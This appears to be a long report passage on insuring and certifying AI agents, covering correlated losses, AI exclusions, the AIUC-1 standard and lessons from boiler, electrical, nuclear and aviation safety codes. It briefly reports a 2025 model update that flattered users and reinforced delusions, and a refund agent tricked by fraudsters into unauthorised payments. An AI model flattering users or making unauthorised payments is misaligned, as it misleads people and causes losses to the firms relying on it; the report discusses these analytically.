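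Cyber insurers also struggled to work out how often attacks happened and what they cost. The Institute for Law & AI explains that most organisations did not have to report incidents such as ransomware attacks, and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

### When one failure produces hundreds of claims

The calculation above assumes that firms' claims are independent of one another. This is doubtful for AI, because Trout and colleagues report that three model developers account for over 80% of deployments. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had started to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A similar change could make many companies' agents too willing to grant refunds at the same time.

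An insurer with 1,000 policies and a claim rate of 2% expects 20 claims a year, costing $10 million. If claims are independent, it will rarely see more than 30. If instead only 1% of firms claim in a normal year, but a fault in a shared model causes another 500 claims once in fifty years on average, the long-run claim rate is still 2% and the pure premium is still $10,000 per policy. In the bad year, however, the insurer faces about 510 claims costing $255 million, against annual premiums of $15 million.

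The insurer would probably see no warning in its own data. There is an 82% chance that ten years pass without such an event, and the recorded claim rate over those years would be 1%, half the true average. A competitor who trusted those records would also undercut everyone else.

Losses can also be correlated through a court ruling that widens liability for AI errors, which would raise the expected cost of many policies at once. Some correlation is reduced because, as Trout and colleagues note, developers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps if the first model stops working, but it is much less useful if that model keeps making bad payments with no sign of a fault.

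So far, insurers have mainly controlled correlated losses through low limits, which cap what the policy pays, and exclusions, which remove certain causes of loss. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of the upstream model for now. That would protect the insurer, but it could remove the cover the bank most wants. The insurer and the bank would also argue after every large loss about whether the fault lay in the model or in the bank's instructions. To settle this, the insurer may have to rerun the agent's inputs on the bare model, which is impossible if the bank kept no logs or the developer has retired that version.

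The wording on what counts as one loss can matter just as much. Suppose the bank's policy has a deductible of £50,000 per loss. If the gang's 40,000 refunds are separate losses of £50, the insurer pays nothing. If they are one loss of £2 million, the insurer pays £1.95 million. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and owners had a similar dispute, with billions of dollars at stake, over whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

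### AI exclusions and AI policies in 2026

Most older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that insurers never priced. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

Insurers have begun to withdraw cover for AI-related harm from general liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that drafts standard American policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for these policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the third applies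 to injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work.

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces a definition of generative AI that covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses. The definition therefore includes both a program that drafts birthday greetings and an agent that moves money, although an underwriter would price them very differently.

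These forms hardly affect the bank's refunds, because general liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses. The bank would seek cover under its professional liability, cyber or crime policies instead. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through professional liability too, and that most clients have not checked. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), the insurer Berkley has gone furthest, with a form it labels "absolute".

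Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. They found that insurers cover some threats explicitly, exclude others and leave others in silent cover, while a fourth group falls outside conventional insurance. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

A few specialist firms sell cover that explicitly names AI, either added to a cyber policy or as a separate policy. These products pay for losses from invented answers, data leaks, copyright infringement and reputational damage, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive and often narrow, and say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much cover. They believe limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards.

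*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes four policy interventions to help the United States develop an insurance market that speeds up AI adoption instead of slowing it. Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents at NIST, and want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. Such a database would immediately help insurers estimate the severity of losses if reports included costs. It would help them estimate frequency only if someone also counted how much companies use AI, since forty wrongful payments in a thousand transactions is a far higher rate than forty in a billion.

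### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than fifty controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Every year, an auditor examines the company seeking certification, and its agent must reach set scores in technical tests, which AIUC repeats every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

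Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 addresses the agent's behaviour. Trout and colleagues compare how each treats hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. ISO/IEC 42001 has a general requirement to define and document checks on the system, but does not mention hallucinations. AIUC-1 requires citations that users can follow and filters that compare answers with source material, and it makes the certificate depend on test results. It has no controls for upstream model or cloud providers, where the worst correlated losses would start.

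AIUC has used a wrongful refund to illustrate the standard. Under control D003, the company shows which tools the agent may use, what limits apply to its transactions, and what it records about each action. The company can also add human approval for sensitive actions. Under D004, testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions. The resulting evidence is close to what the bank's underwriter needs, particularly on severity.

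Quarterly revision keeps the tests up to date with new attacks, but it makes the effect of certification harder to measure. An insurer that wanted 7,300 policy-years from a single edition would need about 29,000 certified firms in one quarter, and as many uncertified ones. A better plan is to record which individual controls each firm has, and to keep their definitions stable where possible, so that claims data can carry over between editions.

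The main criticism of AIUC-1 is its lack of independence. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors, so AIUC-1 has no separate accreditation body like UKAS. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The applicant also chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, although AIUC proposes a definition in its response to the Financial Stability Board.

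AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a reason to certify strictly, because it would have to pay for losses on the agents it certifies. This is reasonable, and it distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, which pays nothing when a bond defaults. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. Some insurance firms earn a commission by writing policies with other insurers' capital, so they can profit from selling more policies while others bear most of the later losses. An outside insurer should therefore ask what share of losses AIUC retains, and request the test results as well as the certificate.

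### The evidence from cyber insurance

Insurers don't have enough claims data on any AI standard to tell whether certification lowers losses. Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, because its insurers have for years required controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and offered discounts of up to 25% for good security.

Trout and colleagues think this has worked. Among the twenty largest American cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quartile had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) averaging 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. They attribute much of the difference to better client selection, mandatory controls and security advice, and note that Beazley and Corvus, two specialists known for such services, also report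 low loss ratios.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best performers and the group average. If twenty equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best five would average about 24 points below the group. A bad year for ransomware would probably increase the variation and widen the gap, even if nobody's underwriting was any better. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio simply by charging more.

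In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose over four years by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. But firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and insurers turn away some careless applicants.

The same problem could produce every number in the earlier example. Suppose careful firms have a claim rate of 1.2% a year, careless firms have a rate of 2.8%, and certification changes nobody's behaviour. If seven-eighths of certified firms are careful but only half of uncertified firms are, the certified group's claim rate is 1.4% and the uncertified group's is 2%. The insurer can still give certified firms a discount, since they are more likely to be careful. But a regulator who made certification compulsory because of those figures would prevent no losses, and insurers could no longer use the certificate to identify careful firms, because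 careless firms would hold it too.

The same caution applies to any lower claim rate among holders of Cyber Essentials, the British government's certificate for basic security controls. To separate the effect of the controls from that of the type of firm, an insurer could offer free certification to a random half of its applicants and compare everyone offered it with everyone not offered it. If only half of those offered certification took it up, the expected gap between the groups would shrink to 0.3 points, and the trial would need over 30,000 policy-years in each group. A cheaper method is to follow the same firms before and after they adopt a control, with similar firms for comparison, but a firm that tightens security after a scare may be changing other things too.

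The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued in a public comment that cyber insurance has not improved security, and asked the US Treasury to recommend a federal reinsurance programme (FDD, 2026). Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical too, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurers will pay the ransom. That objection applies to the gang in the refund example, but much less to an agent that misreads a fee schedule.

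Cyber controls may also have limited value against AI failures. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's finding that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI, so it benefits if they accept that figure. Still, multi-factor authentication clearly cannot stop an authorised AI agent from giving an honest customer the wrong refund.

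### Can insurers discipline AI risk?

One argument in favour is that insurers have their own money at stake. An insurer may have to pay for the damage a dangerous agent causes, whereas an auditor who approves the agent still collects the fee. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) expect risk-based prices to give companies less reason to play down the dangers of their systems. Insurers also see claims from many firms, including cases that settle privately, and can use them to improve requirements, as they did for electrical goods after founding Underwriters Laboratories.

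Anaesthesia is probably the best example of learning from claims. In response to rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began to analyse confidential claims together and publish better practices. Doctors who adopted them received premium discounts of 15–25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the project is widely regarded as a major cause. Anaesthetists could learn from old claims because the human body did not change, but the bank may replace its agent's model twice before one lawsuit ends.

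Price competition makes it hard for insurers to demand strong safety controls. If one insurer requires red teaming and a rival asks only for a two-page form, a bank may well buy from the rival. Trout and colleagues think this is why multi-factor authentication spread too slowly before the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. They want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to demand minimum controls from everyone. A shared standard would make this easier, because a reinsurer could name it in a contract instead of inspecting each insurer's questionnaire.

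The available loss data also don't settle whether the risk is growing. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over that period. They warn that the data are noisy and that the most expensive incidents are getting worse. An insurer could therefore see fewer claims per transaction and still lose more money.

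Rare, catastrophic losses are the hardest to insure. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters costing more than $50 billion. They suggest government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. But *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, published by AI Frontiers, points out that bond investors, like insurers, rely on data from past events.

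The insurer's incentive to prevent losses can stop well below that level. If the bank has £10 million of cover, the insurer pays the same whether a failure costs £10 million or £200 million, and it pays nothing for causes it has excluded. It therefore has little financial reason to demand controls that only prevent the larger loss. A standard based entirely on insurers' requirements would probably have good rules on refunds but weak ones on disasters, so the regulator has to require the controls that insurers don't.

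## How insurers and regulators came to share safety codes for boilers, electrical goods and nuclear plants

Insurers and regulators in the United States have shared safety codes for more than a century. Private engineers wrote the rules for steam boilers, electrical goods and nuclear plants, insurers used inspections to decide whom to cover, and public officials made the rules and inspections hard to avoid.

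### Steam boilers

When a boiler's shell gives way, the hot water inside turns to steam almost at once. *Steam*, a boiler handbook of the period, cites an estimate that a plain boiler at 100 pounds of pressure stored enough energy to throw itself three and a half miles into the air. Scientific American's March 1881 article *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, with 47.

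Those figures came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. According to Design World, it opened in 1866, a year after the steamboat Sultana blew up. It sold inspection and insurance together, and it had good reason to send a competent inspector because it paid if the boiler burst. Its inspectors also recorded the faults they found. The January 1890 issue of The Locomotive, the company's journal, totals 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous, and lists them by type, from leaking seams to overloaded safety valves. With fewer than 200 recorded explosions a year nationwide, the company could learn much more from the defects than from the claims.

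*One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, a slide history by Brennan, reports that Hartford turned this experience into a set of standards in 1888 and that the boiler makers' association adopted them a year later. State law followed only after a boiler explosion at a Massachusetts factory killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts then set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a code that every state could use. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* reports that most states later made the code law.

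The committee included an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler makers, but its code still met opposition. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some boiler makers opposed limits on pressure, some engineers thought the code too complicated, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. The first edition is dated 1914 but came out in 1915. Volunteers chosen for their expertise still write, revise and interpret the code, and ASME invites public comment on proposed revisions before approving them.

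Even with a common code, each state still wanted its own proof of compliance. One campaigner for uniform laws described a boiler with 22 stamps on it. In 1919, state officials therefore founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924 it had commissioned 338 inspectors, and makers had stamped 20,000 boilers with its mark. Registering a boiler cost between 25 cents and $3, depending on its power.

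Many of the inspectors worked for insurers, but they needed a commission from the National Board, and the states decided whose inspections to accept. These shared requirements eased the problem of price competition among insurers. An owner could still look for a cheaper policy, but the new insurer's inspector worked to the same code and could also lose their commission for passing a bad boiler.

Deaths per person fell roughly a hundredfold. ACHR News' *Report Cites Causes of Boiler Accidents* gives the National Board's count as nine deaths in 1998 and 21 in 1999, and its *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002) gives 14 in 2000 and 12 in 2001. That is an average of 14 a year, in a population more than five times that of 1880. The modern count includes pressure vessels that are not boilers and draws on reports from public authorities and insurers, according to FMLink's *Boiler and pressure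 vessel injuries increase sharply, says report*, whereas the old count missed many explosions. Both differences suggest that the true fall was even larger.

The code's share of the fall is much harder to determine. Over the same 120 years, steel replaced wrought iron, makers began to X-ray welded drums, and reliable flame controls appeared. Sawmills also switched from steam engines to electric motors, which removed many boilers from the places where they had exploded most often. Private inspection alone had not solved the problem by 1887, when Hartford was 21 years old and the country recorded 198 explosions, though there were probably more boilers by then too. This is some evidence for compulsory inspection, but it doesn't separate the law's effect from that of better boilers.

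A construction code does not deal with everything that goes wrong after construction. Human error played a part in 86% of the incidents in 2001. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), on a 2017 explosion at a St. Louis box factory, lists corrosion, repair, and inspection and regulation among the key issues.

### Electrical goods

Electrical goods posed a different problem because insurers could not send an engineer to inspect every item. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, opened a small laboratory in Chicago with $350 of equipment and funding from fire insurers. It later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL's *129 Years* dates the laboratory's first test report to March 1894 and its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, to 1903.

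Merrill soon found that testing a sample did not reveal much about the goods that customers bought, since a manufacturer could submit a good switch and then sell a worse one. In 1906 UL introduced a label, which it allowed only on goods that matched the approved sample. Merrill described the system in a 1914 speech, reproduced in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012). UL's inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary, and tested what came off the line. Sixty per cent of UL's work now took place outside its laboratories. In some industries it also bought back articles that had been in use for months or years, tested them again, and compared the faults each month.

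Merrill also described two checks on UL's judgement. The Chicago and New York laboratories tested electrical goods with the same apparatus and compared results, which Merrill said were identical. A council of 22 outside experts, including the head of the federal Bureau of Standards, had to approve each report before UL released it.

No general law required manufacturers to obtain the UL label, but it became hard to sell equipment without it. Fire insurers had helped to produce the National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, and many cities made it law. The code left local inspectors to approve equipment, and since few of them had a laboratory, they looked for the label. This gave builders good reason to buy labelled fittings, and large retailers came to ask for the label too.

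Insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) at first. By 1916, manufacturers' test fees covered its costs and the insurance industry stopped supporting it directly, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history. This created a conflict of interest, since each manufacturer would like an easy test for its own product. But manufacturers were paying for a label that city inspectors and insurers already trusted, and the label would have been worth little if UL had passed everyone. A new certifier that depends on its clients' fees from the start has no such reputation to protect.

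UL issued about 40 million labels in the year before Merrill's speech, up from 30 million the year before that. More than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the UL mark by 1923, and UL marks now go on more than 22 billion products a year, according to UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. These figures show that the label was popular, but not whether labelled goods caused fewer fires. The case for UL as a safety measure therefore rests mostly on its method, especially the factory visits and retests.

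### Nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, covered the owners' liability to the public. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks the pool made real efforts to monitor its policyholders, but concedes sceptics' point that the accident happened anyway. One reason the monitoring didn't prevent it may be that most of the loss fell outside the pool's cover. Insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion, according to US Senate testimony by the head of the nuclear industry's lobby group (Fertel, 2009, *Statement for the Record*).

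The plant owners already had a financial interest in one another's safety. Under federal law, if claims from an accident at one reactor exceed its liability cover, the owners of all the others must contribute. In 2009 the maximum was $100.6 million per reactor, or more than $10 billion across 104 reactors. Congress added this requirement in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners built no effective system of self-policing until after the accident. The possibility of a future payment seems to have influenced them less than the public backlash that had already begun. They now realised that they were "hostages of each other", since another accident at any plant could lead to closures across the industry.

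The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied it as a model for offshore drilling and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report. At the time of the study, INPO sent a team of about 20 to each of 66 sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that visit and could not come from the company under inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing its report. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only at ticking boxes.

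Each plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough for a shutdown. About 40% received a 1, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president read out every plant's grade to the chief executives of all 26 companies in a closed room. Any chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there and then.

The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage to the plants themselves. Its staff may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies, and it charges top-rated plants less. NEIL also requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, though no member had tried to show this. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance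 at each site. Only NEIL sells it, so no rival can win customers by setting looser requirements. A company that left INPO could therefore lose its insurance, and with it the right to run its reactors.

INPO still needed the regulator when a company resisted. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep at work. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response and sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several executives lost their jobs. The episode established INPO's authority, but it took more than three years.

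By 2009, the NRC reported that unplanned reactor shutdowns had fallen nearly tenfold and that workers' exposure to radiation was about one-sixth of its 1985 level. These improvements were not all due to INPO, because after 1979 the NRC also tightened its rules, ordered changes to plants and expanded a programme that stations at least two of its inspectors at each one. Every plant also got its own control-room simulator after the accident, whereas the whole industry had previously shared four.

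Serious accidents are too rare to compare year by year, but a rough calculation is possible. Trout cites a 1981 study that found insurers' premiums implied one case of core damage per 400 reactor-years. A government report had estimated one per 20,000, and a later study of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981. At the insurers' rate, they would have had about ten cases of core damage, but they have had none. Either the risk fell a lot or the insurers had overestimated it from the start.

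All this happened with very little openness. INPO shows a plant's results only to company chief executives and site managers, except that NEIL can see them on visits and INPO warns the NRC about serious problems. INPO shares lessons with other plants on a private website after removing the plant's name. Secrecy probably makes engineers more candid with visiting colleagues, but it also prevents the public from checking whether a plant deserved its rating of 1. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has at times accused INPO of inspecting too gently and questioned its dependence on industry money. The arrangement is easier to accept because the NRC has its own inspectors on site and publishes its own data, so outsiders don't have to rely on INPO alone.

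### Which of these conditions AI meets

Boiler insurers could count many losses and even more defects. Everyday AI losses, such as the bank's wrongful refunds, can also be counted, but insurers have not pooled their records. Court cases are little help because they mostly concern older and less autonomous systems, according to Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*. (Dawson works for Armilla, which insures AI.) Insurers could count defects, as Hartford did. If every laboratory sorted the failures it found in AI agents into the same categories, insurers would soon have thousands of records. They would then have to learn which kinds of failure come before expensive losses, as a cracked plate comes before an explosion.

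Counting defects works only for dangers that somebody has thought to look for. Trout's review of cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism concludes that insurers price recognised risks fairly well but do badly with risks they have not considered. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, much as many older policies now cover AI without mentioning it. After the attacks, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

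The leading AI developers share an interest in avoiding one another's accidents. Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" could damage the whole industry, and sees the beginnings of an INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers. But electricity companies mostly served separate territories, so they could lend engineers to a struggling neighbour without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one that skimps on safety gets all of the extra sales but shares the damage to the industry's reputation with the others. They also have trade secrets to protect from visiting peers. The oil spill commission raised similar worries about copying INPO in offshore drilling, where companies were more varied and their technology less uniform. Banks that use AI agents have even less of a shared interest, since a refund scandal at one bank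 may send its customers to another.

Few inspectors of AI have the power to stop a system from being used. An insurer can decline to cover the bank's refund agent, but the bank can generally run it uninsured. Trout would change this for the largest developers by requiring them to carry substantial insurance against catastrophes. To push them into forming a mutual like NEIL, Trout would not let them meet the requirement through an insurer owned by a single developer. One objection is that nobody knows how to price an individual developer's risk. Trout replies that even if their prices are crude, insurers can still make safeguards a condition of cover and charge more for larger operations. For the much larger number of companies that use AI agents, the boiler system is probably a better model. A regulator could commission inspectors who work for insurers or certification bodies, and forbid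 any agent to move more than a set amount of money until one of these inspectors has approved it.

AI changes much faster than boilers did. A boiler stamped in 1924 was much the same ten years later, apart from wear, and inspectors knew where to look for that. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the findings of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. AI is easier to certify than a light switch in one respect, because every copy of a model file is identical. Merrill needed inspectors in 1,000 factories because each switch might differ from the sample. But a switch stays the same after it leaves the factory, while the bank or its supplier can change the agent overnight, so AI inspectors have to watch for new versions instead of bad copies.

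## Assurance in aviation, cars and medical devices, and how much of it fits AI

Under the standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices, engineers first list what could go wrong, grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, and then work most carefully on the parts that could cause the worst hazards. The boiler code could treat every boiler as something that might explode, but an airliner has thousands of functions, and their failures range from a dead reading lamp to a crash. Testing them all equally hard would waste most of the effort.

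### Aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the standard as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and evidence that they have been met. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has closely matching guidance, so a manufacturer can prepare much the same evidence for both agencies.

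Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, which determines the software's level, from A to E. These levels grade how carefully a company must work rather than how much confidence an assessment supports. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, lists the number of objectives at each level, and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the test coverage.

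| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No coverage target |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Level C has more than twice as many objectives as level D. Level A has only nine more than C, but the number that need an independent check rises from 8 to 33, so these checks account for much of the extra rigour.

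To illustrate the coverage column, suppose the bank's payment system has the rule "pay the refund if it is £50 or less and the caller has passed the identity check". For level C, one test in which both conditions are true is enough, because it runs the payment code. Level B also requires a test in which the system refuses the refund. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", both tests would still pass as long as the second used a refund over £50 and an unidentified caller. Level A requires tests that change one condition at a time, which would expose the error.

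Engineers must also be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, because code without a requirement is either useless or does something nobody asked for.

The safety assessment also sets target failure rates, such as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody can run a test for a billion hours, so DO-178C relies on careful development. The standard doesn't state most of the reasons for trusting this approach, and a NASA report for the FAA had to reconstruct them as an explicit argument. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), investigators have not attributed any commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the standard.

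### Cars and medical devices

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach for road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how hard it is for the driver to prevent harm. If all three ratings are the worst possible, the function gets level D, the strictest of four, with a target of less than one failure in 100 million hours. If any one rating is a step better, the level drops to C.

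These rates apply to hardware, which fails at random. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy has the same faults from the first day. Both standards therefore prescribe methods for developing software, as DO-178C does. NASA lists ISO 26262's level D among the levels that call for the most demanding kind of test coverage.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when a system works as designed, such as a camera system mistaking a child for a traffic cone. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer first tests the scenarios it knows to be dangerous, then searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely a driver is to meet one that it missed (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*). The standard leaves out deliberate attacks, which would be a serious omission for an AI agent that fraudsters try to trick.

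The medical device standard ISO 14971 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as the AI Act does. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to remove the hazard through design, then add a safeguard, and only then rely on warnings. Following the same order, the bank would first consider taking away the agent's power to pay refunds, then capping them, and as a last resort telling customers that the agent makes mistakes.

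ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer writes its own criteria, which is one reason to want an outside reviewer. In the EU, a notified body reviews most diagnostic software before it goes on sale, although a scandal over French breast implants showed how much such a body can miss. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices itself. It lets accredited outside firms do the first review of some lower-risk devices, but it still makes the decision.

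### Where machine learning breaks the method

All these standards assume that somebody wrote down what the software should do and that somebody else can check the code against it. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is the aviation industry's joint statement of concerns about machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the difficulties from the point of view of three aviation companies.

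The first difficulty in applying these assurance methods to AI is writing the requirements. An engineer can write that a car shall brake for pedestrians, but nobody can completely define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Developers instead collect labelled pictures and train a model to derive a rule from them. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) acknowledge the appeal of leaving requirements implicit in the data, but warn that this works badly for rare events such as accidents.

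The learned rule is a long list of numbers. The small pedestrian detector that Borg and colleagues used has about 7.5 million, and no engineer can trace any one of them to a requirement. Test coverage is also much less informative for a network. A test of ordinary code runs some lines and skips others, but a network computes every neuron on every input, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

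An AI system's behaviour depends on its training data, which the older standards hardly mention. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a study of eye scans in which the error rate depended on how the labels were decided. The same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote.

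*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester who repeats a question may get a different answer. This is probably the least of the problems, because testers can run each case many times and a pedestrian detector needs no randomness. A harder problem is that a right answer to one input is only weak evidence that the model will be right on a slightly different one. An aircraft's computer may also run the model differently from the machines that trained it, so the manufacturer has to test it again after installation.

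Finally, engineers can list a system's hazards only if they know what it is for. A pedestrian detector has one purpose, but the model behind the bank's agent can also translate a contract or suggest a dose of painkillers, and a customer may ask it to do either.

### Safety cases and the new standards

Most of the repairs use a safety case, which starts with a claim such as "this car is safe enough to drive itself on these roads in daylight". The company divides the claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence and states its assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, in a format called Goal Structuring Notation.

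The evidence still needs scrutiny. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) cites earlier work on the pitfalls of familiar arguments for autonomous systems, including compliance with standards, field tests, simulation and a good record in use. A good record, for example, provides little evidence about a new model.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but the project team had treated the work as finished. Everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

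UL 4600, UL's standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, is meant to make such omissions harder. It requires an independent assessment and a safety case that addresses long lists of hazards and common mistakes, but it sets no pass marks and prescribes few tests. This suits a technology for which nobody knows the right tests, but two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether an argument is good enough.

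ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It covers the training data, the model and monitoring on the road, and requires an argument that the remaining errors don't create unreasonable risk. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full ISO standard.

Aviation has been slower. SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In August 2025 it also invited comments from non-members through EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

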